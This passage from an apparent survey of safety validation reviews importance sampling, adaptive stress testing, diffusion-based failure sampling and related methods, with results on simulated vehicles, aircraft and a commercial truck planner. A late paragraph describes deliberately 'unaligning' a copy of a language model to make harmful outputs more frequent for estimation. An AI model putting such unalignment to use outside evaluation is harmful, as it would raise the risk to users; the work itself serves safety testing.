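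The method assumes that weak and strong agents fail in related ways. If the last stage of training introduced a new kind of fall, the predictor would rate the starts that lead to it as safe, the tester would hardly ever run them, and the estimate would be too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this. They also tried a simpler search, which shows how much an agent's failures can change as it trains. It replayed the starts that had caused falls during training, and for one of the five humanoids it found no failures, because the final agent had learned to handle those starts but still fell from others.

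They suggest also running Monte Carlo tests and using the Monte Carlo estimate if those tests find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it can still miss rarer failure modes, as Monte Carlo usually does. They confirmed that their own estimates were accurate by running the humanoid 20 million times to find the true rate, which a developer who needs the faster method cannot do.

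### Changing a few vehicles at critical moments

Real traffic makes the dimension problem worse, because a drive involves the choices of many vehicles over many seconds. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, distort very few of them. They first built a simulated motorway from recorded driving in Michigan. Every second, each background vehicle picks one of 33 manoeuvres, a lane change to either side or one of 31 accelerations, as often as real drivers did in the same situation. Then they added the adversarial part:

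1. For each manoeuvre open to a nearby vehicle, multiply the chance that a driver would choose it by the chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. The product is its *criticality*.
2. Find the vehicle with the highest total criticality. If the total is zero, leave all the traffic alone.
3. Otherwise, draw that vehicle's manoeuvre from its natural distribution with probability ε, and in proportion to criticality with probability 1 − ε. All other vehicles drive naturally.
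4. Record the ratio of the manoeuvre's natural probability to its altered one. The product of these ratios is the weight of the run.

Suppose one driver in a thousand would cut in at a certain moment, and no other manoeuvre is dangerous. With ε = 0.5, the simulated driver cuts in about half the time. Runs with a cut-in are then weighted by 0.002, and runs without one by 2.

The ratio is exactly 1 for every choice the tester leaves alone, so those choices add no variance. In the earlier braking example, small shifts to forty irrelevant readings multiplied the number of runs by 22,000. Feng and colleagues prove that the variance has two parts. One depends only on the altered choices, and the other measures how much the outcome still depends on the rest. The second part is small if a few vehicles determine whether there is a crash, and they note that crashes with only one or two vehicles accounted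 for 91.5 per cent of fatal injuries on US roads in 2018. In their simulations, the method altered 1.5 to 1.7 per cent of the manoeuvres near the tested car.

They tested two driving models in stretches of 400 metres, until the 90 per cent confidence interval extended no more than 30 per cent either side of the estimate:

| Tested car | Miles per crash | Tests in natural traffic | Tests in altered traffic | Acceleration |
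|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 | about 500 times |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 | about 6,000 times |

The second car crashed in 4.6 per cent of tests in altered traffic, nearly 300,000 times as often as in natural traffic. After weighting, the crash rate matched the rate in natural traffic, both overall and for each of five crash types.

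The method's weak point is how it estimates the chance that a manoeuvre leads to a crash. Feng and colleagues treat the tested car as a black box, so they calculate this chance for a *surrogate*, a standard model of driving behaviour. In *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) deliberately used a surrogate that was more cautious than the tested car, and the estimated crash rate failed to converge to the true one. If the cautious surrogate would avoid a crash, the criticality is zero and the traffic stays natural, so the crash occurs only as often as in ordinary driving. In theory the estimate is still unbiased, but a tester who stops after 100,000 runs will probably never see that crash.

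Yang and colleagues mixed three surrogates with different driving styles, which removed the error for all three cars they tested. It also reduced the acceleration to between 27 and 36 times, or between 43 and 46 times when they tuned the mixture to each car. These figures do not replace the earlier ones, because they come from a different scenario, an overtaking manoeuvre. But they suggest that part of a very large acceleration comes from having a surrogate that resembles the tested car, which a tester cannot count on.

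Later projects have adopted the method, including the simulation platform *TeraSim* (2025) and a driving test for autonomous cars proposed in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025). Dangerous events are so rare in recorded driving that a simulation built from the recordings may produce them at the wrong rate. The newest version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), addresses this by giving each simulated driver some chance of making particular errors and adjusting these chances until the mix of crashes matches the real statistics as closely as possible. The rare-event estimate then depends on a frequency-based one, the count of human crashes.

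*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticizes some researchers for reporting failure rates without statistical evidence that those rates reflect real-world outcomes. Feng and colleagues altered only the traffic, so their crash rates do not include crashes that start when the car misreads a camera image.

### Mapping the failures with a surrogate

A surrogate can also stand in for the whole test. The runway-detection network of Moss and colleagues takes an image from an aircraft's camera during an approach, and a failure is a runway that it does not detect. This is a component-level failure, since an aircraft can miss the runway in one image and still land safely. They varied two things, the angle of the approach and the distance to the runway. Their method, *Bayesian safety validation*, goes like this:

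1. Fit a Gaussian process, as in Bayesian optimisation, to the results so far. Here it predicts the chance of failure at every combination of angle and distance.
2. Test three new points: one where the uncertainty is high, one on the predicted boundary between success and failure, and one drawn at random from the predicted failures. All three choices favour conditions that are likely in operation.
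3. Repeat until the budget runs out.
4. Lay a grid of 500 by 500 points over the map, and add up the operational probability of those where the model predicts failure.

The method found 571 failures in 999 images, where Monte Carlo testing would have found about six. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 in 1,000, and it had settled after a little over 400 images. The accuracy of the estimate depends on the mix of test points. With 90 tests on an artificial problem that had two separate failure regions, the full method had an error of 3.6 per cent, compared with 94 per cent for a version that tested only the predicted boundary, because that version kept refining the edge of one region.

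The final number is calculated from the fitted map. If the network fails in a small patch between the tested points, the map shows the patch as safe and the estimate leaves it out. A stable estimate shows only that the map has stopped changing, and Moss and colleagues had no true value for the runway detector to compare it with. The method also needs much more computation as variables are added. Adding time of day, weather, roll angle and the choice of airport would bring the total to six variables, and a grid of the same fineness would have about 10¹⁶ points. They suggest other proposal distributions for such cases but demonstrate the method only on problems with one or two variables. They also note that the estimate depends heavily on the assumed distribution of angles and distances, which they had not learned from flight data.

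### Proposals that depend on the state

The cross-entropy method missed half of the pendulum's failures because it used the same push at every moment. Delecki and colleagues used a neural network that takes the pendulum's current state and outputs a bell curve for the next disturbance, so the method can push left when the pendulum leans left and right when it leans right. The network has to describe one time step instead of a whole sequence of disturbances.

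In each round, the method simulates a batch of runs with the current network. A new run replaces an old one with a probability that depends on the ratio of their importance weights. These weights include a factor that is close to 1 for failures and falls smoothly towards 0 for safe runs. The method then retrains the network on the runs it has kept. The final estimate uses all 50,000 runs from all the rounds.

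The table gives the average error and its standard deviation over ten trials:

| System | Time steps | Monte Carlo | Cross-entropy | State-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 20 | −39% ± 99 | −54% ± 5 | −4% ± 6 |
| Car at a pedestrian crossing | 100 | +15% ± 36 | −22% ± 11 | −2% ± 13 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 40 | +30% ± 55 | −18% ± 50 | −5% ± 27 |
| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 200 | +39% ± 88 | +63% ± 175 | +6% ± 10 |

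The F-16 result is the most impressive because the problem has 1,200 dimensions, with six disturbances at each of 200 steps. The true probabilities, between 2 and 7 in 100,000, are estimates from ten million Monte Carlo runs. They are uncertain by 4 to 7 per cent, so the small biases in the last column may not be real.

A proposal that depends on the state can still give unreliable estimates. Delecki and colleagues also tried an older method that trains a state-dependent proposal by reinforcement learning. In the aircraft test, its estimates were on average 91 per cent too low, with a standard deviation of only 10 points. Their own method still uses a single bell curve for each state. If two opposite disturbances could both lead to failure from the same state, the network may learn only one of them, and the estimates would again be too low and vary too little. Their method also needs access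 to the simulator's state, which some companies would not give an outside tester.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines the levels of multilevel splitting with a mixture of proposals whose parts can cover different failure modes. On numerical test problems, the method was accurate for probabilities from 1 in 100 down to 1 in 100,000, and it outperformed two related methods by a wider margin as failures became rarer.

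*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* estimates much smaller probabilities, for harmful events that result from randomness in an AI agent's own outputs. The method trains a copy of the agent to produce the event more often while keeping the estimate stable. It was tested on more than 300 events, as rare as one in a billion, using models with up to 2.6 billion parameters. Each event had an independently estimated reference probability. The vehicle experiments described here have no comparable check below about one in ten million, but this method doesn't cover failures that begin with the weather or another driver.

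*Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) proposes an importance-sampling estimator with a *finite-sample* guarantee, a limit on the error that holds with a stated confidence after a given number of runs. The usual error bars are only approximate, and a few very large weights can make them meaningless. Testers can rule out such weights by drawing a fixed share of the tests from the disturbance model. If the share is a tenth, no weight can exceed 10.

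A tester can guarantee little without assumptions about the system. Out of 100,000 such tests, 10,000 are ordinary random runs. A failure mode that the rest of the proposal misses completely could have a probability of 3 in 10,000 and still have a 5 per cent chance of not appearing in any of those runs. To support a claim that the probability is lower, the tester has to assume something about where failures can occur: that near-misses lead to them, that weaker agents share them, or that the surrogate crashes wherever the real car would.

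## Simulation experiments: sampling the full range of failures

To decide what to repair, engineers need to know the different ways a system can fail, which neither a failure probability nor a single failure shows. *Evaluation as Evolution* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving policies against the same adversary in simulated traffic. Two of them, a lane-following planner and a car-following model, each crashed in 51 per cent of runs. But the planner had side impacts in 43 per cent of its runs, while the car-following model had front, side and rear impacts, each in about a quarter of its runs. The third policy, which was partly learned, crashed half as often, but at nearly 20 metres per second instead of about 2.

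To see the full range of failures, a tester needs many failures in the proportions in which they would really occur, which means sampling from the failure distribution. The system in the earlier example fails when a standard normal disturbance is above 4 or below −3. About 98 per cent of its failures come from disturbances below −3 and 2 per cent from those above 4, so a thousand samples should include about 23 of the rarer kind.

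Samples from the whole distribution also make better training data. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) warn in *RADIUM* that retraining a system on failures that over-represent some cases makes it overfit to those cases and become less robust.

### Markov chain Monte Carlo

Markov chain Monte Carlo can sample from the failure distribution even though P_fail is unknown, because it uses only ratios of densities, in which P_fail cancels. The simplest version starts from a known failure x and repeats three steps:

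1. Add a small random change to x to get x′.
2. If x′ is not a failure, stay at x.
3. If x′ is a failure, move there with probability p(x′)/p(x), or always if the ratio is above 1. Otherwise stay at x.

Suppose the system fails above 4 and the walk is at 4.2. If the random change leads to 4.1, the walk always moves there, because 4.1 is more likely than 4.2. If the change leads to 4.5, the walk moves there with a 27 per cent chance. It never moves to 3.9, because the system does not fail there. In the long run, the share of time the walk spends in any region equals that region's share of the failure distribution.

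Convergence can take a very long time, though. If the system also fails below −3, a walk that starts near 4 has to jump seven units in one step, because it rejects everything in between. With steps that have a standard deviation of 1, that practically never happens. Until then, every sample is a failure, but all of them come from the mode that accounts for 2 per cent of the total.

*Tempering* makes the crossing easier by replacing the ban on safe runs with a penalty that starts at zero and grows, as in neural bridge sampling. At first the walk moves freely among ordinary disturbances, and as the penalty grows it settles into a nearby failure mode. Testers run many walks in parallel so that different walks can settle into different modes.

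If the simulator is differentiable, the walk can also use the gradient. Write π(x) for the density it is sampling from. The proposed move is then

x′ = x + τ ∇ log π(x) + √(2τ) z

where τ is the step size and z is standard normal noise. The first two terms are an ordinary gradient step towards likelier failures, and the noise stops the walk from settling on a single one. The acceptance test changes slightly, to allow for the fact that a step uphill is now more likely than the step back.

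### Sampling failures and repairs in turn

Dawson and Fan (2023), in *A Bayesian approach to breaking things*, use these walks to repair a system as well as to break it. Let θ stand for the settings of the design and J(x, θ) for the cost of a run, which is high when the run goes badly. They sample from two densities in turn:

failures: proportional to p(x) · exp(J(x, θ))

repairs: proportional to p(θ) · exp(−average of J(x, θ) over the current failures)

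Here p(θ) describes which designs the engineer considers reasonable. The alternation matters because a repaired design may survive the old failures but have new ones.

They tried this on teams of robots that search for hiding robots, on swarms of up to ten drones that must stay in radio contact in uncertain wind, and on power grids with up to 80 transmission lines. The wind alone took 1,280 numbers to describe. They compared the method with adversarial gradient descent, which alternates between the same two steps but only follows the gradient. They ran each finished design on 100,000 random test cases.

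On the drone and power-grid problems, the designs from gradient descent handled every failure the method had predicted, but the random cases contained a long tail of further failures. An engineer relying on the predictions would have wrongly concluded that the repairs were complete. Training against random conditions had the same result. Only sampling predicted failures that matched the worst of the random cases. On the robot-search problem, gradient descent also predicted useful failures, so its weakness depends on the problem.

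The density for failures differs slightly from the failure distribution. Adding 5 to the cost of a run multiplies its weight by 148, so how far severity outweighs likelihood depends on the units the engineer uses for cost. *RADIUM*, the extended version of the method, fixes this with a failure threshold J*. Its density is p(x) · exp(−[J* − J]₊), where the bracket equals J* − J for runs short of failure and levels off for runs beyond it. The worst failure then counts at most 2.7 times as much as a borderline one.

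Like rare-event estimates, Dawson and Fan's predictions depend on the simulator and the disturbance model, but some of the repairs carried over to hardware. After the repair, a robot arm that had been knocking over a bottle pushed it aside without toppling it.

### Starting the walk at a likely failure

A walk that accepts only failures must start from a failure, and if that failure is very unlikely, the walk can take a long time to reach typical ones. In *Failure Analysis of Autonomous Systems with RL-Guided MCMC Sampling* (2025), NASA researchers Lipkis and Agogino therefore find the starting point with adaptive stress testing, which uses reinforcement learning to search for the most likely failure. The walk then begins at the peak of the failure distribution.

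They also estimate the failure probability by tightening a penalty on safe runs, measuring how fast the logarithm of the total remaining weight changes at each setting, and adding up the changes. This is a continuous version of the product of ratios in neural bridge sampling.

The first test simulated a drone whose altitude changes randomly at each of five steps, with a standard deviation of 1 metre. It fails if it drops 15 metres. The exact probability of failure is 9.9 in a trillion, and after about ten million simulated flights the estimate was 8.6 in a trillion, with a standard error of a factor of 1.8. Monte Carlo testing would produce one failure in about 100 billion flights on average. The problem is easy, however, because an engineer who knew to shift every altitude change down by 3 metres could use importance sampling and reach a 10 per cent error in about 770 flights.

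The second test is closer to real debugging. A hovering drone has to stay inside a square, but a sign error in its controller prevents any correction when the drone is on or very near one of the square's diagonals. The controller works well elsewhere, so ten million random flights produced no failure. Reinforcement learning found the diagonal escape routes in about 10,000 trials, without access to the controller's code, and the walk then produced a large set of failures along them. A plot of these failures would show where the bug is.

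### Diffusion models conditioned on the score

A walk explores slowly when there are hundreds of disturbances, and a bell-curve proposal often has the wrong shape. In *Diffusion-Based Failure Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, Delecki, Schlichting and colleagues (2024) instead train a diffusion model, the kind of neural network used in many image generators, to produce disturbance sequences.

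Training starts from example sequences and blurs each one in K small steps:

xₖ = √(1 − βₖ) · xₖ₋₁ + √βₖ · noise

After the last step, almost nothing but noise is left. The network learns to undo one step at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a new sequence. Delecki and colleagues also give the network the robustness score that each example produced. The tester can then request a sequence with a particular score, including zero.

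At the start there are no failures to learn from, so the method works towards them:

1. Draw sequences from the disturbance model, run the system on each, and train the network on the sequences and their scores.
2. Set a threshold at the median score of the batch (or a lower quantile for hard problems).
3. Ask the network for new sequences, with requested scores spread evenly between the threshold and failure.
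4. Run the system on them to get their true scores, and add everything to the data.
5. Lower the threshold to the median of the new batch, retrain on all the data at or below the previous threshold, and repeat from step 3 until the threshold reaches failure.

Steps 2 and 5 resemble the cross-entropy method and multilevel splitting. Step 3 differs because it requests scores lower than any in the network's training data. In one of the test problems, a simulated lunar lander, about one run in 1.8 million fails. Multilevel splitting that kept half the runs at each level would need 21 levels to reach failures that rare, but the diffusion method was limited to ten batches. On the simplest problem, removing the score from the network's input raised the number of rounds from four to eight.

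They tested the method on five problems:

| Problem | Numbers in one disturbance | What counts as a failure | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | 2 | Both numbers are extreme | 3.6 in a million |
| Pendulum | 100 | It tilts more than 30 degrees | 2.1 in 10,000 |
| Road intersection | 96 | Two cars come too close | 2.0 in 10,000 |
| Lunar lander | 400 | It lands off the pad | 5.6 in 10 million |
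| F-16 ground collision avoidance | 1,200 | It hits the ground | 1.1 in 10,000 |

In the first problem, failure requires one standard normal number to be at least 3 and the other to be at least 3 or at most −3. These conditions have probabilities of 0.00135 and 0.0027, and their product is the probability in the table.

### Density and coverage

To judge each method's samples, Delecki and colleagues collected 1,000 true failures for each problem by Monte Carlo testing. Around each true failure, they drew a ball just large enough to reach its fifth-nearest neighbour among the others. They then generated 1,000 samples with each method and calculated two measures.

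*Coverage* is the share of balls that contain at least one generated sample. It is low if the method misses part of the failure distribution. *Density* is the average number of balls each generated sample falls into, divided by five. It is low if the method produces failures that hardly ever happen, and it can exceed 1 if the samples crowd into the most common region. Even a perfect sampler would have a coverage of only about 0.97, because there is a one in 32 chance that the five samples nearest a ball's centre, out of both sets together, are all true failures, which leaves the ball empty.

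The other methods were the cross-entropy method with a mixture of two bell curves and adaptive stress testing. All three used the same number of simulations. These are the averages over five repetitions for the two problems with the most disturbances:

| Problem | Method | Share of samples that fail | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar lander | Diffusion | 67% | 0.65 | 0.88 |
| | Cross-entropy | 0% | – | – |
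| | Adaptive stress testing | 91% | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| F-16 | Diffusion | 69% | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| | Cross-entropy | 42% | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| | Adaptive stress testing | 41% | 0.16 | 0.002 |

On the lander, adaptive stress testing had the highest share of failures but almost no coverage, because its samples were close copies of one failure. It is designed to find a single failure, so the comparison reflects a difference in purpose as much as in quality. A high failure rate does not measure variety. On the F-16, the cross-entropy method's coverage varied greatly between repetitions, with a standard deviation of 0.36, compared with 0.005 for the diffusion model. The diffusion model took longer to run, 7.6 hours on the F-16 compared with 0.7 for the cross-entropy method.

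The samples also revealed the failure modes. For the pendulum, they formed two clusters, a steady push to the left and a steady push to the right. For the lander, the two clusters were constant errors in its measured position and angle, which made it drift to one side or the other. An engineer can use this to look for sensor faults that produce a constant offset.

Unlike the cross-entropy method, the published training loop does not weight runs by p(x)/q(x), and nothing in it provides a theoretical guarantee that the generated failures occur in the right proportions. The evidence that they do is the measured density and coverage. The method also returns samples rather than a failure probability.

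### An intersection with varied traffic

In the five problems above, every run starts from the same situation. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Wang, Schlichting and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to a car that crosses an intersection while another car approaches from any of four directions, with random starting positions and speeds. The disturbances are errors in the other car's measured position and velocity. Wang and colleagues trained one diffusion model for each direction, with the starting situation as an extra input. In the last three columns of the table, the first figure is for the diffusion model and the second for the cross-entropy method.

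| Direction of the other car | Collisions in random runs | Collisions in generated runs | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1.5 in a million | 21% / 0% | 0.90 / – | 0.80 / – |
| North | 7.6 in 10,000 | 0.5% / 1.3% | 0.96 / 0.67 | 0.90 / 0.48 |
| West | 2.2 in 100,000 | 0.9% / 0.7% | 0.87 / 0.77 | 0.43 / 0.24 |
| East | 9.3 in 100,000 | 1.6% / 1.4% | 0.89 / 0.64 | 0.78 / 0.38 |

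The diffusion model's density and coverage were higher in every direction where a comparison was possible. In the eastern case, the cross-entropy method produced too many collisions of very rare kinds, which explains its density of 0.64. The diffusion model still missed more than half of the western collisions.

The gain in efficiency varied widely. Generated runs collided about 150,000 times as often as random ones in the south, but only about six times as often in the north, even after 90 hours of training, and the cross-entropy method did better there. The lower rates may partly reflect the set-up, since the other car behaved randomly and the same sensor errors could end in a collision or a safe crossing. Wang and colleagues suggest the rates are also lower because a model that covers many kinds of failure has to include some that are less certain to happen.

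### Exponential tilting

Most of the densities in this section have the same form, the ordinary probability multiplied by an exponential of some score:

p_β(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β S(x))

where S is higher for runs that look more like failures. Statisticians call this *exponential tilting*. Among all distributions with a given average score, the tilted one is the closest to the original, according to a standard measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It therefore distorts ordinary conditions as little as possible.

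Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, work out when tilting helps. It makes failures more common exactly when the average of exp(βS) is higher for failures than for safe runs. If every failure scores at least m more than every safe run, the share of failures after tilting is at least

1 / (1 + e^(−βm) · (1 − P)/P)

If P is one in a million, this reaches one half when βm is 13.8. Real scores rarely separate failures so cleanly. Khandait and colleagues also warn that tilting exaggerates any errors in the model of ordinary behaviour wherever the score is high.

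One method trains a diffusion model on ordinary runs of a system, then tilts it with a score learned from a few simulations. A rival method, FReaK, replaces the system with a simpler linear model and optimises that. On ten requirements for an automatic gearbox, FReaK found a violation every time, while tilting never found one for three of them. Two of those three concerned gear changes, where many inputs have exactly the same score, so the gradient gives no direction. Tilting did better on a long requirement about the gaps between five cars in a line, where it needed 10 to 18 simulations on average and FReaK needed 110. Tilting's count excludes the 4,000 example runs used for training, although the same trained model serves every requirement for the system.

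These experiments stop at the first violation, so they measure how fast tilting finds a failure but not how many kinds it finds. A strong tilt may well reduce the variety. For the line of cars, Khandait and colleagues set β to 100, at which the tilt weights a failure 22,000 times as heavily as one that scores 0.1 lower.

### Training on the generated failures

Guo and colleagues also tilt a diffusion model, one trained on recorded traffic. At each denoising step they push a few vehicles towards a collision but penalise larger pushes, which keeps the motion close to normal driving. They choose the vehicles using a map of which pairs are on course to collide soonest, and use a small language model to filter out implausible choices such as parked cars.

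On nuScenes this caused collisions in 60 per cent of runs, compared with 51 per cent for STRIVE, and the traffic was more realistic. Collision rates depend heavily on the tested car and the set-up. In the CCFM comparison, STRIVE's rate was less than half as high as it was here.

They then retrained the lane-following planner on the generated collisions. In scenes not used for retraining, its failure rate fell by 30 to 37.5 per cent. The planner also drove more cautiously in those scenes, which may explain some of the improvement. Because the same generator produced the test collisions, the result does not show whether the planner got better at avoiding failures that the generator seldom produces.

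### Rare outputs of language models

Researchers now use the same estimators for language models, treating the random choice of each word as the disturbance. The September 2026 paper *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* reports that for one family of events, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, importance sampling was on average more than 800 times as efficient as Monte Carlo testing, with the training of the proposal included. After training, each estimate for the smaller model took only 128 samples. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95 per cent of its estimates were typically within a factor of about 16 of the true probability, which is accurate enough to tell one in a billion from one in a million. A rival method based on Markov chains never produced the event when its probability was below about one in 100,000. A 2025 study by Jones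 and colleagues forecasts how the risk grows as users send more queries. It measures how likely each query in a test set is to draw out a rare behaviour, then extrapolates from the extremes of that small sample to the far larger number of queries in deployment, much as hydrologists forecast a hundred-year flood. It does not use importance sampling.

### Judging coverage when the true distribution is unknown

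Coverage and density compare generated failures with true ones, which come from Monte Carlo testing. This testing took two billion simulated landings for the lunar lander, or 520 days on one processor core, and 707 million runs for the southern approach to the intersection. Wang and colleagues spent three weeks on a computer cluster and set the sensor noise high enough for collisions to occur at a reasonable rate. Developers need the new method only when they cannot run this much Monte Carlo testing, and without that testing they cannot calculate the method's coverage.

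The true failures are themselves a sample, and a sample of 1,000 may not include a mode that accounts for 3 in 1,000 failures or fewer. If such a mode does appear, missing it lowers a method's coverage by only about 0.003. For the system that fails above 4 and below −3, never finding the failures above 4 would lower a sampler's coverage by about 0.02. Coverage therefore measures how much of the failure probability a method has found, and missing a rare but catastrophic mode hardly lowers it.

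Testers have some partial checks, the simplest of which is to repeat the whole procedure with different random seeds. The cross-entropy method's coverage of the F-16 failures varied so much that a few repetitions would have exposed the problem. Testers can conclude less from agreement between repetitions, since adaptive stress testing had very low coverage on the lander every time.

Symmetry can also help show whether samples cover the full range of failures. The hovering drone's square, wind and faulty controller are the same in all four diagonal directions, so its failures should be divided equally among the four. Lipkis and Agogino could see from a plot that the early samples were uneven, without knowing the true distribution. Samples in which a pendulum only falls to the left would fail the same check.

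Testers can also do ordinary random runs, as Dawson and Fan did, and look for any that are worse than the predicted failures. As with importance sampling, this check misses the rarest failure modes, which are the ones testers need these methods to find.

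## Tests on commercial driving software and real vehicles

Researchers developed most of these methods on simple driving models, some of which crash often. Commercial software fails far less often, so it is a harder test. In July 2026, Warner and colleagues from Stanford University and Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company, published what they describe as the first use of adaptive stress testing and diffusion sampling on a commercial planner. They first tested with random sensor noise. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for following the vehicle ahead, crashed in 40.1 per cent of runs. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 runs, so with 95 per cent confidence it fails in fewer than about 1.5 runs per thousand under this noise.

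### A truck and a vehicle that cuts in

In the main scenario, another vehicle moves into the truck's lane on a motorway, and the noise described earlier shifts its perceived position. If the vehicle is x metres ahead and y metres to the side, the standard deviations in metres are

σ (along the road) = 1 + 0.02x

σ (across the road) = 0.2 + 0.00625y

For a vehicle 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, they are 2 metres and 0.225 metres.

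Real sensor errors are often skewed and differ between sets of hardware, so the noise model is an upper limit rather than a measurement. Warner and colleagues argue that a truck whose sensor meets this limit should be at least as safe as the simulated one. Their argument covers the size of the errors but not how long they last. The braking car crashes about four times as often with a constant error of standard deviation 1 metre as with independent errors of standard deviation 2 metres. A sensor within the limit can therefore be more dangerous than the noise model.

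After training each method for 1,000 runs, they evaluated it on 300 more:

| | Random testing | Adaptive stress testing | Diffusion sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation runs | 2,000 | 300 | 300 |
| Runs with a collision | 0% | 94.6% | 3.1% |
| Computing cost per collision | – | $0.023 | $0.518 |
| Average log-probability of the noise | – | −2,870 | −1,491 |
| Average squared impact speed | – | 165 | 115 |

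The costs exclude training, which cost about 11 dollars for adaptive stress testing and 16 dollars for diffusion sampling. The squared speeds correspond to impacts at roughly 13 and 11 metres per second.

Adaptive stress testing caused 30 times as many collisions as the diffusion method, but with far less likely noise. The log-probabilities differ by 1,379, so the probability density is lower by a factor of about 10⁵⁹⁹. Part of that gap may come from the length of the runs, because the log-probabilities are summed only until the collision. Even so, an engineer who wants to know what will go wrong on the road learns more from the diffusion failures.

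The collision rate also depends on the tester's settings. When Warner and colleagues reduced the penalty for a run without a collision from 10,000 to 500 in shorter trials, the collision rate of adaptive stress testing fell from 96 to 45 per cent, and the average log-probability rose from −5,360 to −2,465. With a higher learning rate, only 3 per cent of runs ended in a collision, and the log-probability was −1,186. The study does not estimate how often the truck would crash, and neither 94.6 nor 3.1 per cent is a measure of it.

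The failures from adaptive stress testing also resembled one another, the same mode collapse that earlier experiments found. When Warner and colleagues changed the cut-in distance by 5 metres in either direction, the trained policy caused a collision in all 200 runs. This shows that the pattern works in similar situations, although noise this extreme might make the planner fail in many other situations too.

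They called a collision unavoidable if preventing it would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. By this rule, four of the nine diffusion collisions were unavoidable and five were failures of the planner. But the required braking passed the limit an average of 0.23 seconds before impact, whereas the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds earlier, at 2.24 seconds before impact. The truck might therefore have avoided some of the four by braking earlier. In ten other diffusion runs, the time to collision fell below 1.5 seconds without a crash.

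### Grouping failures by their noise

An engineer can't repair a planner from several hundred lists of random-looking errors. Warner and colleagues therefore used *principal-component analysis*, a standard way of finding the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a dataset:

1. Write the noise from each failing run as a row of numbers in time order, and subtract the average row.
2. Find the pattern over time along which the rows differ most, then the pattern that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on.
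3. Use the amounts of the leading patterns to sort the failures into groups.
4. Convert each group back into a noise sequence and replay it in the simulator.

Suppose every crash of the braking car came from a sensor that froze at a slightly different reading each time. The errors would then differ between runs only by a constant, so a single pattern would describe them all.

For the truck, the analysis produced three groups, which Warner and colleagues call "eigenfailures". Errors along the road mattered more than errors across it, and the errors just before the collision mattered most. All three reconstructed sequences caused collisions in both the original scenario and similar ones. They also revealed a flaw in adaptive stress testing, which added unnecessary errors to the right just before impact, even though a crash required errors to the left.

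The groups come from 300 failures that adaptive stress testing found, so they cannot include any kind of failure that the method missed. For errors along the road, the first three patterns explained only 40 per cent of the variation, which suggests that much of the noise in these failures was incidental.

### The openpilot assessment

Warner and colleagues gave the truck's planner a position directly, so they did not test the software that finds vehicles in camera images. An earlier paper, *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019), tested such software as part of openpilot, Comma AI's driver-assistance system for motorways. At the time, more than 4,500 cars were using openpilot, and they had covered over 10 million miles.

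Each run put openpilot on a simulated motorway with five other cars for up to ten seconds. A disturbance consisted of 426 numbers that set the weather, the cars' starting positions and speeds, and how the other cars drove. A run counted as a failure if the time to collision fell below 0.1 seconds. Norden and colleagues found failures by multilevel splitting, trained a neural network to generate more like them, and used that network as the proposal distribution for importance sampling.

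The estimated failure rate was about one in 10,000 runs. At 20 metres per second a run covers 200 metres, so this is about one failure in 2,000 kilometres (1,250 miles). Plain random (Monte Carlo) testing would have needed about a hundred times as many runs as splitting for the same precision. For events more common than one in a thousand, however, it was more efficient than splitting.

The failures fell into four groups, defined by the weather (bright sun or rain) and the difference in speed between the cars (small or large). In one of the sunny crashes, glare blinded the camera, and the vision software correctly reported high uncertainty about the position of the car ahead. The planning software mostly ignored that uncertainty and used the average position estimate, which had shifted too far forward, so the vehicle accelerated into the car ahead. Separate tests of the two components would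 have missed this failure, because the vision software's uncertainty estimate was correct and the planner's path was safe for the position it received.

The estimate does not apply directly to a car on the road, because the simulation left out radar and the driver. Most cars with openpilot also had radar, which the simulator could not model, and the software disengages if the driver stops paying attention. Radar or the driver might have prevented some of the crashes.

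### A real car in simulated traffic

A tester can include the behaviour of a physical car by driving it on an empty track among simulated traffic. Each lap takes time, so only a few hundred tests are possible. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues trained the simulated vehicles to make each test more informative.

The new method builds on the earlier one, which altered a few vehicles' manoeuvres at critical moments. A formula still selects the vehicle and the dangerous manoeuvre, but a neural network now sets the probability of that manoeuvre. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because, at almost every moment of a drive, nothing the other vehicles do affects whether there is a crash.

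To see why the training can leave such moments out, write π(a|s) for the probability that the network chooses manoeuvre a in situation s, and q(s, a) for the expected final reward after it. The average contribution of a situation to the training update is

Σ π(a|s) · q(s, a) · ∇ log π(a|s), summed over the manoeuvres a.

If the choice of manoeuvre makes no difference, q(s, a) has the same value v for every manoeuvre. Since π · ∇ log π = ∇π and the probabilities add up to 1, the sum becomes v · ∇1, which is zero. On average the network learns nothing from the situation, but random variation in the estimates of q still disturbs the training. *Dense reinforcement learning* deletes these situations and joins the remaining ones, so that the reward from a crash passes directly to the decisions that led to it. In practice, Feng and colleagues keep the moments when, according to a rough model, a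 crash could follow within about a second.

In one experiment, this removed 80.5 per cent of the runs completely and 99.3 per cent of all time steps. A network trained on all the data never improved, while one trained only on the remaining data learnt to cause crashes.

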